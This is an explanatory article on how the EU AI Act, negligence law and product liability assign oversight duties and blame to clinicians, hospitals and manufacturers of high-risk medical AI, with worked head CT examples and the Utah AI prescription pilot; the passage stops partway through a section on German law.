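# Human oversight duties and liability for clinicians supervising high-risk medical AI

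## What a clinician supervises, and how the law assigns blame

Human oversight of medical AI means that a person supervises the system and can understand its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. This supervising clinician is usually a doctor or nurse. Lawmakers increasingly require such supervision, most prominently in the EU, where the AI Act mandates it for "high-risk" systems (broadly, AI in medical devices that need outside assessment and AI that triages emergency patients). Much older law applies when a patient is harmed. The patient can sue, and a court must then decide whether the clinician took reasonable care and who owes the patient money.

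### What medical AI does

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) describes medical AI as a family of systems that each put the clinician in a different position.

Most regulated AI devices read medical images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, had 1,614 entries on its public list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026, and 76 per cent were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A typical tool marks a suspect region on a scan and assigns it a probability. Some tools also triage, moving a scan with a suspected emergency to the top of the radiologist's worklist and pushing other patients' scans down before anyone has opened them. Decision-support systems combine many kinds of patient data to estimate risk or propose treatment. Ambient tools transcribe a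 consultation and draft the note.

How much a clinician can check depends on what the AI produces. A radiologist can look at the same image that the AI analysed. A doctor who receives a risk score usually cannot redo the calculation, and can only judge whether the score fits the patient. Errors in a drafted note can be hard to spot because the note looks finished and the error may be a plausible phrase. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for an American surgical society, gives the example of a language model that summarises a pre-operative workup and invents a "history of cardiac arrhythmia" for a patient with a healthy heart. Whoever signs that summary would have to check it against the chart to find the error.

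Some newer systems carry out tasks instead of advising on them. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service. The patient picks from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah had to waive rules for the company before the pilot could start (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In practice, the AI has had modest independence. It completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. Utah has still expanded the experiment to include pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have agreed to take part (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician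 experiment expands*, 2026).

### Checking, monitoring and auditing

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, having a doctor in the room is not enough. An organisation has to assign someone the job and train them for it.

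The timing of supervision makes the largest practical difference. When a clinician checks each output before use, as a radiologist does when reading a scan marked by AI, nothing reaches the patient without her approval. Monitoring means watching a system that is already acting. In one example from Gaube and colleagues, an automated insulin pump adjusts doses while its user follows the glucose readings and can override a dose or switch the automation off. Clinicians review the pooled data later, roughly every quarter. Those reviews are closer to auditing, which examines past cases in bulk or by sample and mostly protects future patients.

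Doctronic's pilot is designed to reduce physician review in stages. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. In the last phase, a physician reviews only a random sample of renewals, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. The doctor's exposure to blame changes with each phase. A doctor who approves a dangerous renewal in advance has made a decision about that patient, much as if she had written the prescription herself. When review comes afterwards, the patient may have taken the tablets before she opens the file, so much depends on how quickly she reviews it. Under random sampling, most patients harmed by a bad renewal would have no reviewing doctor to blame, and would have to bring their claims against the company or whoever decided that a sample was enough.

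Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight by who does it. A radiologist who corrects the AI's report on one patient exercises "real-time" oversight. Senior radiologists and safety staff exercise "systemic" oversight when they review alert rates, overrides and incident reports across many cases, perhaps every week or month. Compliance officers and regulators enforce legal and contractual obligations. One person can hold more than one of these roles, but radiologists reading individual scans cannot detect some failures. If a hospital replaces its scanners and the AI begins to miss small bleeds, each radiologist might see one miss in a month and think little of it, while someone with the pooled figures would see a pattern. If the hospital gives nobody those figures, radiologists cannot make up for it by reading each scan carefully.

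The overseer also needs the relevant information, enough time, the skill to interpret what she sees and the authority to override the AI. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement without these gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

### Three bodies of law

Product and AI regulation governs whether a system may go on the market and on what conditions. Regulators such as the FDA enforce it, mainly against manufacturers, although the EU's AI Act also places duties on the hospitals that use the systems. Professional regulation governs who may practise medicine. A licensing body can investigate a doctor and restrict or remove her licence even if no patient was harmed. Compensation law, which for clinicians is mainly negligence, determines whether an injured person receives money and from whom.

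In the Utah pilot, a prescription renewal could comply with the state's agreement, worry the medical licensing board and still lead to a claim for damages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) grants the company relief only from specified regulations and expressly preserves every legal remedy for anyone the AI harms. The licensing board's head told Perrone that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news, and eleven board members called for a halt because of the risk of side effects and drug interactions. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the department replied that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase.

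A breach in one field of law does not automatically count as a breach in another. According to Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, using an unapproved device can be strong evidence of negligence in English law, but a judge still has to find that the clinician's conduct was unreasonable. Similarly, a doctor who follows clinical guidelines will ordinarily have good evidence of reasonable practice, unless the guidelines themselves are flawed, and a doctor who departs from them needs an explanation. American courts sometimes go further and treat the violation of a safety statute as a breach of duty in itself, though the patient must still prove that the violation caused the injury.

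Regulatory compliance does not give immunity from liability, because a regulator's authorisation of a device does not prove that a particular radiologist used it carefully in a particular case. Many regulatory breaches also injure nobody. A hospital that fails to keep required logs may have to answer to a regulator, but a patient whose radiologist read the scan correctly has nothing to claim for.

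### What a negligence claim requires

*Costs of clinical negligence* (2025), a report by the UK's National Audit Office, defines clinical negligence as failing to meet a legal duty of care and directly harming the patient as a result. A patient therefore has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. American malpractice law has much the same structure.

A professional who examines a patient owes that patient a duty of reasonable care. AOP's *What is a clinical negligence claim and what must be proved?*, a guide for optometrists, describes this part of the negligence test as "almost always made out".

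Most of the argument about AI concerns breach. A clinician breaches her duty when she falls below the standard of care, meaning the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same field. The test is objective, so inexperience is no excuse. According to Berz, the law imposes liability for a wrong choice only if it was unreasonable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal panel backed by the Ministry of Justice, applied this test to AI in a 2026 statement. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the panel regards reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and sees a risk of negligence both in overseeing an AI's outputs poorly and in using a tool without understanding it well enough.

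Many claims that look strong fail on causation. The patient must show, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. *Clinical Claims*, from University Hospitals of Liverpool Group, explains that the breach need not be the only cause, so long as it made a material contribution. But if there was a good chance that the harm would have occurred anyway, a claim is unlikely to succeed, according to NHS Resolution, the body that handles claims against the English health service. AI can make causation harder to prove, especially if nobody kept a record of what the system displayed. English courts can partly make up for this where the defendant's own breach created the gap in the evidence. Judges then view the patient's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically, according to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere,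 2026).

Damage means an actual injury or loss. A clinician who signs a dangerously wrong AI report may have been careless, but the patient has no negligence claim if a colleague corrects the report in time to prevent any harm.

### Who else may have to pay

An AI system has no legal personality, so a court cannot order it to pay compensation, and no one can be liable for its errors in the way an employer is liable for an employee's. A person or an organisation has to pay instead, and often it is not the person who made the mistake.

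Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its staff's negligence even when the employer is not at fault. If a nurse carelessly ignores an AI alert for sepsis, the hospital owes the patient compensation even if its managers did everything properly. An employer can be vicariously liable for AI-related harm when an employee acted wrongfully while using the AI, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains, but not when only the AI went wrong.

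A non-delegable duty, which an organisation still answers for when others carry out the task, closes part of that gap. Mandagere relays the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust (the public body that runs hospitals in England) buying a diagnostic AI from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care that the trust took on. Mills & Reeve note that the trust can then seek a contribution from the developer. A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. Hashimoto and colleagues give the examples of adopting an unverified system, skipping its updates and keeping it running when it performs badly.

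Strict product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product. The patient has to prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a software fault makes a CT scanner's built-in AI erase part of an image, the manufacturer may owe damages even if its engineers tested the machine conscientiously. It is less clear whether software on its own counts as a product. Clyde & Co suggest that under the UK's 1987 statute, a scanner with embedded AI might count as one while a chatbot might not.

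Indemnity is an arrangement, by insurance, state scheme or contract, under which someone else pays a liable party's damages. It does not change who is found at fault. When a patient sues an NHS trust that belongs to the main state scheme, NHS Resolution takes over the claim, but the trust remains the legal defendant. In Utah, Doctronic agreed by contract to hold the state's AI office harmless against claims arising from its pilot. Hashimoto and colleagues note that companies may also use indemnity clauses to allocate risk when they supply AI to hospitals.

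### The flagged bleed and the missed bleed

A patient comes to a hospital's emergency department with a severe headache after a fall and has a head CT scan. The hospital's AI tool flags a suspected bleed inside the skull, highlights the region and gives a probability. The radiologist, a hospital employee, looks at the spot, takes it for a harmless calcification and reports the scan as normal. The bleed is real, treatment comes too late, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

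Dismissing such a flag is unremarkable. Gaube and colleagues, who use AI-assisted head CT as one of their worked examples, note that calcifications can confuse these tools and that false alarms wear down the people who use them. Radiologists have the authority to override the AI because it is sometimes wrong, so its being right on this occasion does not establish negligence. Duty and damage are clear enough. On breach, the court has to decide whether a reasonably competent radiologist, given the same scan and flag, could have reported the scan as normal. It matters how visible the bleed was, how long this radiologist spent on the scan, and what she knew about the tool's record.

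Causation then depends on whether prompt treatment would probably have prevented the patient's brain damage. Suppose it would have spared 40 in 100 such patients. Without other evidence, an English claimant would ordinarily lose, because the damage would probably have happened anyway. If the figure were 60 in 100, the claimant would ordinarily win and recover full compensation. If the radiologist was negligent, the hospital is vicariously liable. A claim against the developer is less promising because its tool found the bleed, although a patient's lawyer might argue that the radiologist had learned to ignore the tool after frequent false alarms.

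In the reverse case, the scan and the injury are the same, but the AI doesn't flag the bleed. The radiologist agrees with it and reports the scan as normal. She may never have seen the bleed, or she may have suspected one and dropped the suspicion because the AI had found nothing. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, a Japanese analysis, discusses a similar hypothetical in which a physician retracts a finding to agree with the AI. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. Her position looks worse if she suspected the bleed, because she abandoned a correct reading.

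The developer is now an obvious defendant, but a missed bleed does not by itself prove a defect, since no detection tool catches everything. The radiologist's liability depends on how visible the bleed was. If a competent colleague would have seen it unaided, the AI's failure to flag it is a poor excuse. If it was so faint that most competent radiologists would have missed it too, she was probably not negligent, and the patient would have to pursue the developer or the hospital that chose the tool.

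## What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats AI systems as products and sets stricter rules for those that pose more risk. The rules for high-risk systems include human oversight and apply mainly to two parties. The provider is the developer or manufacturer that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation or professional that uses it. For the head CT tool that misses a bleed, the provider is the company that sells the tool and the deployer is the hospital. The radiologist is neither, although the oversight depends on her.

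The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to anyone. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emergency triage systems and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route to high-risk status is through product law. Under Article 6(1), set out on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Annex I includes the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples such as blood.

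The MDR sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Manufacturers can certify most Class I devices themselves. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that all other devices need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products. Under the MDR's software rule, a program that informs diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default, IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or lead to surgery, and III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The head CT tool needs a notified body in any of these three classes, so it is high-risk.

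Whether Class I software counts as high-risk is more contentious. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reads the Commission's draft guidelines on classification to mean that a manufacturer cannot avoid high-risk status by self-certifying. That is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1)'s third-party assessment condition, because a device that its maker may lawfully certify alone does not seem to need such an assessment. The question matters little today because the MDR leaves hardly any clinical decision software in Class I, but it would matter more if lawmakers relaxed the MDR's software rule, which they are considering.

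The July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health. A feature that schedules a scanner's appointments might therefore no longer be high-risk. The change doesn't exempt diagnostic software, because software that is itself a medical device doesn't have to be a safety component to count as high-risk.

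The second route, Article 6(2), depends on what the AI is for. The sensitive uses listed in Annex III include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and tools that classify emergency calls (point 5(d), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to draft examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. A chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service is also high-risk. A tool that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords, without classifying the calls, falls outside this category.

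Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of a person's health as profiling, so the provider of a triage tool would struggle to rely on it. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a clinician review the output. Osborne Clarke reports that the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a factor in deciding whether a system is high-risk.

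Some tools qualify as high-risk by both routes. Software that sorts emergency patients by clinical urgency can be both a medical device and a triage system, and under the draft guidelines its provider must satisfy both sets of rules. Another Annex III heading, biometric categorisation, could cover tools that infer a patient's stage of disease from gait or an electrocardiogram. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026, and the guidelines will not bind courts.

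### Article 14: what the provider must build

Article 14, "Human oversight", regulates the design of the system. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that high-risk systems "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. An example of such misuse would be a tired radiologist accepting every negative result without looking.

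To comply, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a display that shows where on the scan the AI found a suspected bleed. It can also, or instead, identify measures for the hospital to put in place, such as training or a rule that the radiologist forms her own view before opening the AI's result. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which clinicians use it. An insulin pump that changes doses by itself would need more oversight than a tool that only marks an image.

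Article 14(4) then lists five things that the overseer must be able to do.

She must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. With the head CT tool, that means knowing that it may miss faint bleeds and that calcifications can trigger false alarms. She could not learn either of these from a single accuracy figure supplied by the provider.

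The Act requires that a supervising clinician be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The clause emphasizes systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which describes most diagnostic AI. It requires the provider only to make this awareness possible, not to show that clinicians who are aware of the bias actually resist it.

The radiologist must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the tool displays "12%", she needs to know whether that is the chance of a bleed in this patient or a raw score on the developer's own scale. A highlighted region can also mislead her if she assumes the AI has cleared the rest of the scan.

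A clinician overseeing the system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. A radiologist who writes her own report can easily do this by typing a different conclusion. It is harder when the AI has already acted. If a triage tool has moved a patient down the queue, a nurse can reverse the ranking only if she sees it while the patient is still waiting.

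Finally, the supervising clinician must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. If she stops an image reader, she can read the images without it. Stopping an insulin pump can be dangerous, so its provider has to work out in advance what insulin the patient will receive after the halt.

The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities, so providers can argue about how much is enough. The Act requires a second human check only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it (Article 14(5)). It has no such rule for cancer diagnosis, so a hospital can assign one radiologist per scan and still comply with the Act.

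In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately deal with design and context as causes of automation bias, and that authorities will find the awareness requirement hard to enforce. The point about context seems right for hospitals, because a manufacturer can write a clear warning about over-reliance but does not decide how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour.

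### Article 26: what the hospital must do

Article 26 sets out the hospital's own duties as a deployer. Its second paragraph is the closest the Act comes to regulating the supervising clinician. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

A hospital fails the competence requirement if it assigns oversight to a junior doctor who cannot interpret the scan. Staff probably lack the necessary training if they have never seen how the tool fails. A nurse lacks authority if she has to find a consultant before she can change a triage ranking she disagrees with. Support is the vaguest of the four requirements, but it should at least cover enough time to check the output and someone to call when the system malfunctions. The Act sets no minimum reading time or maximum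 caseload, and Article 26(3) leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources.

The hospital must also take measures to ensure that staff follow the provider's instructions for use, so its duties depend heavily on what those instructions contain. If they limit the head CT tool to a second check, a hospital that lets it clear scans that no clinician has read has breached the Act as well as the instructions. A provider could be tempted to shift the work to the hospital simply by writing instructions that require careful review of everything, but the provider must still design a system that people can oversee in practice.

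The hospital must monitor the system for as long as it uses it. Article 26(4) requires the hospital to make sure input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, so a hospital that replaces its scanners should check whether the system suits the new images. If the hospital has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger patients, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products). After a serious incident (broadly, one involving death or serious harm), the hospital must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

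Deployers must suspend use of an AI system when they have "reason to consider" that it poses a risk. A hospital that never compares the AI's results with final diagnoses may have no such reason until a patient dies, and it would then struggle to argue that it had monitored the system.

Hospitals must keep any automatically generated system logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for medical litigation, because a patient may learn only years later that a tumour was visible on a scan. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may satisfy the regulator but be unable to show a court what the radiologist saw on her screen.

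Some duties depend on how a system qualifies as high-risk. When an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is using the system. A hospital must therefore tell a patient if her place in the emergency queue depends on AI. Article 26 does not require the hospital to tell a patient that an AI device reads her scan, although other laws may. Public authorities must also register their use of Annex III systems, and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using any high-risk system in the workplace, however it qualifies.

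### What the Act asks of an individual clinician

The Act creates almost no direct duties for a clinician employed by a hospital. Article 14 requires the AI system's provider to enable her to oversee it, and Article 26 requires the hospital to choose, train and support her. Neither requires her to check each output, resist automation bias or override an AI that is wrong. Those obligations come from her employment contract, her professional regulator and negligence law. For example, a radiologist who drops her own suspicion of a bleed because the AI found nothing may be careless, but she does not infringe the Act.

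A self-employed doctor can be a deployer herself. Article 3(4), which Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes, defines a deployer as any "natural or legal person" or public body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. This includes a dermatologist who runs her own practice and licenses a tool that classifies skin lesions. Article 26 makes no exception for small practices, so she must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep whatever logs she controls, report serious incidents and stop using the tool if it appears dangerous. She must also assign oversight to someone competent and trained, and if she works alone, she must fill that role herself.

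In less clear cases, the deployer is whoever uses the system "under its authority." A freelance radiologist who reads scans in a hospital with the hospital's software is probably using it under the hospital's authority, so the hospital remains the deployer. If the hospital sends its scans to an outside reading company that runs its own AI, the company is more likely the deployer. Many contracts predate the Act and do not address this, so a hospital that outsources its night reading would be wise to agree with the company on who monitors the tool.

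A deployer can also become a provider. Osborne Clarke warns that an organisation that changes the purpose of an AI tool may take on the developer's obligations. A clinic that set up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients could become responsible for designing the system for human oversight under Article 14, for technical documentation and for the provider's other duties, which few clinics could manage.

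The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies to both hospitals and self-employed doctors. It took effect on 2 February 2025 and covers AI systems generally, including tools that draft consultation notes, even if they are not high-risk. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. EU lawmakers said they made the change because strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones most.

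A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the amended Article 4 duty an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary one. A hospital that offers sensible training now complies with Article 4 even if some doctors learn little from it. It could still fall short of Article 26 once that applies, because the amendment did not change the requirement that the people it assigns to oversight have the necessary competence and training.

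### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

Product regulators usually test the product itself. An assessor can open the head CT software, find the button that dismisses a flag and confirm that the manual mentions automation bias, but it is much harder to establish that radiologists will notice when the AI is wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily test for the effective oversight the Act requires, which includes overseers properly understanding the system's limits and staying aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it.

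Assessing compliance with Article 14 by checklist would be cheap, but a provider could meet every item and still sell a tool that clinicians follow blindly. Assessors could instead have clinicians work with a tool that gives some deliberately wrong outputs, and count how many errors they catch. This would come closer to measuring what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but it would be expensive, and somebody would have to choose a pass mark because the Act does not set one. If radiologists catch 70 per cent of the planted errors, it is unclear whether the tool passes, or whether that should depend on how many they would have caught without AI.

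The result might not carry over to another hospital either, since specialists who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful than a junior doctor at four in the morning. A notified body assesses the device before sale, without observing how night staff use it. The hospital can observe that use but did not design the device. Article 14 covers the design of the device for human oversight and Article 26 covers the hospital's use of it, but neither requires anyone to test the device with the staff who will supervise it.

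Harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has formally recognised, might help, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. But the standards are late, and EU lawmakers gave that delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Regulators have begun to fill the gap with guidance. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is devoted to Article 14. The July amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, so hospitals should eventually receive official advice on what "necessary support" means. Such guidance can help a hospital decide what to organise and record, but it does not define how effective oversight must be to comply.

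### Who can be fined

Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* puts the main ceiling on fines for breaching these duties at €15 million or, for an undertaking (broadly, a business), 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This ceiling applies to providers that fail to meet their obligations, including making the system comply with Article 14, and to deployers that breach Article 26. The percentage sets the ceiling once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a hospital group with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a lower ceiling of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

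For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The July amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. If the self-employed dermatologist's practice turns over €400,000 a year, the most she could be fined for breaching Article 26 is €12,000.

An employed radiologist faces no fine under this tier because she is not a deployer. Public hospitals may also avoid fines, since Article 99 lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. Hospitals with identical failures could therefore face different penalties depending on their country and whether they are public or private.

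The €15 million tier of fines does not cover Article 4, the AI literacy duty. Member states have to set their own penalties for other infringements like this one, which can include warnings and non-monetary measures, so the consequences vary by country. Fines under the Act do not go to injured patients. Whether a patient can rely on a breach of the Act when claiming damages depends on other law, including national negligence rules and the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

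### When the duties begin

The July amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced the original start dates with later, fixed ones. EU lawmakers blamed delays in setting up national authorities as well as the missing standards.

| Rule or system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy, Article 4 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Emergency triage under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
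| Medical devices under Article 6(1) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Both later dates apply to a triage tool that is also a medical device. As the amendment is worded, the Annex III duties would start in December 2027, and the additional duties for medical devices would start in August 2028.

The Act largely exempts systems already on the market, so its dates matter less than they appear to. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the amendment's recitals, which explain how to read the law, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt the whole type and model. A company that sells its first copy of a head CT tool in July 2028 could keep selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 14.

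The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers, so a private clinic using an unchanged older tool would owe no Article 26 duties for it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system is unchanged. The Act does not define "public authority", so whether a particular public hospital counts as one may depend on national law.

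Significant changes to old products bring the full set of high-risk obligations, which gives companies a reason to leave those products alone. Retraining a model on images from newer scanners might make it safer, but it could also count as a significant change. How regulators interpret "significant" will determine how many hospitals ever have to apply Article 26 to the tools they already own.

### The proposal to take medical devices out

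The device rules may change again before they apply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR and the in vitro diagnostics regulation, COM(2025) 1023. One of its changes would move both laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which would exempt medical devices from most of the Act.

For products in Section A, the Act applies in full alongside the product law. For high-risk AI in Section B products, Article 2(2) leaves only a few provisions in force, mainly the classification rule, some rules on real-world testing and the articles that amend other EU laws. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply, and neither does Article 99 on fines. If the head CT tool fell under Section B, the hospital using it would have no duty under the Act to assign a competent overseer, monitor the system or keep its logs.

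The design duty could return through device law. When the EU moved machinery to Section B in July 2026, it required the Commission to write equivalents of the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. If lawmakers followed that model for medical devices, manufacturers would still have to build systems that clinicians can understand and override. But the provisions to be carried over for machinery don't include Article 26, which requires hospitals to choose, train and support their overseers. The MDR applies mostly to manufacturers and contains little on how hospitals should staff the use of a device. Under the machinery model, the hospital's duty would therefore disappear from EU law, and any such duty would have to come from national rules on medical devices, professional regulation and negligence.

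Emergency triage would stay in Annex III. Oddly, a tool that ranks patients without assessing them clinically would therefore keep the full set of oversight duties, while software that diagnoses strokes would lose them. It is unclear whether the Annex III duties would still apply to a triage tool that is also a medical device, because Article 2(2) limits the rules for systems classified through Section B products and does not mention systems that qualify by both routes.

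Manufacturers mainly argue that the AI Act's requirements overlap with those of the MDR, under which they already need a notified body, a risk management system and clinical evidence. Osborne Clarke calls the interaction between the two frameworks "a defining challenge for medtech developers". Speakers at a Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society conference in Barcelona also wanted a more streamlined framework for AI in health care, though they cautioned against over-reliance on the technology, according to the society's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. Patients would also be worse off if heavy paperwork kept useful tools off the market.

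However, the EU lawmakers wrote in the July amendment that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it deals with risks specific to AI such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. They also let companies merge the paperwork, for example by handling AI risks within their existing quality management systems. For patients, the strongest objection to the move is that duplication, a complaint about manufacturers' obligations, does not explain why hospitals should lose a duty that the MDR never imposed on them.

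The law already provides a less drastic remedy. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements can be limited for Section A products because the product law protects people equally well. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission could reduce the design duty for medical devices if it found an equivalent in the MDR, while hospitals would keep their duties. That would spare manufacturers real duplication and address most of the industry's complaint without the side effects of Section B.

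The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version of the reform that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection organisations, welcomed progress on the reform but warned that the member states' own version would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks, but the concern applies directly to AI. If the reform moved more software into Class I, fewer tools would need a notified body, and the reclassified tools could fall out of the high-risk category even if medical devices stayed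 in Section A.

Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a single text. Until they do, medical devices remain in Section A, and hospitals have to prepare for Article 26 to apply to new AI devices from 2 August 2028.

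## Who pays in the EU when oversight fails

The AI Act gives an injured patient no claim for damages. Article 85 lets her complain to the market surveillance authority, which can investigate the hospital but does not award compensation. A claim against a clinician or hospital depends on national fault law, which differs from country to country. A claim against the manufacturer depends on product liability rules that the EU first harmonised in 1985 and that change on 9 December 2026.

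### What a breach of the AI Act proves

The simplest way to use a breach is as evidence of fault. Suppose a hospital lets a locum supervise a head CT tool without training them on it. Article 26 requires training, so the hospital would find it hard to argue that a reasonable hospital would have skipped it. Ampovska (2026) accepts this use in *Thresholds of agency in medical artificial intelligence*, writing that breaches of the Act's preventive duties "can inform subsequent liability determinations". The patient must still show that the breach made a difference. If the locum already knew from another job how the tool fails and misread the scan anyway, the lack of training did not cause the error.

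This evidence is mainly useful against the hospital. An employed radiologist is not a "deployer" under the final Act. Ampovska treats individual professionals as "users" with oversight duties of their own, but that term comes from the draft, and the final Act replaced it with "deployer". The tool's instructions are more useful against the radiologist. If she opens the AI's result before reading the scan, contrary to the instructions, the patient can argue that a competent colleague would have followed them.

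German law offers a second route. Under section 823(2) of the Civil Code, anyone who culpably breaches a statute intended to protect other people owes damages to those it protects. The patient would not have to establish separately what reasonable care required, because the statute would define it. It is unsettled whether Article 26 is such a statute. The Act aims to protect health, and the duty to assign competent overseers clearly bears on patient safety. But the Act relies on public authorities for enforcement, and duties such as keeping logs look administrative. A court could reasonably treat some paragraphs of Article 26 as protective and others not.

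The diesel emissions litigation shows that courts can take years to settle whether an EU rule protects individuals. German courts long refused to treat EU vehicle approval rules as protecting individual car buyers. In March 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case against Mercedes-Benz, that the rules do protect them, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then allowed buyers to claim for negligent breaches. The question matters less for patients, because German negligence law already covers careless bodily injury. It mostly doesn't compensate purely financial loss, which is all the car buyers had suffered.

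The duties in Article 26 begin in December 2027 for emergency triage systems and in August 2028 for medical devices such as the head CT tool. Before those dates, no court can find a breach of Article 26, and an expert witness could at most cite it as a description of what careful hospitals already do.

### Germany: a specialist's care, and help with proof

German doctors owe their patients the care that the profession generally accepts at the time of treatment. A radiologist must meet the standard of a competent specialist. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues, 2026), the profession has not yet developed such standards for AI, so the test is objective diligence instead. A doctor may use AI and doesn't guarantee that it works, but she can be liable for using it carelessly or without learning enough to judge whether it is safe to use.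 If the method is new and relatively untested, she must also explain that to the patient.

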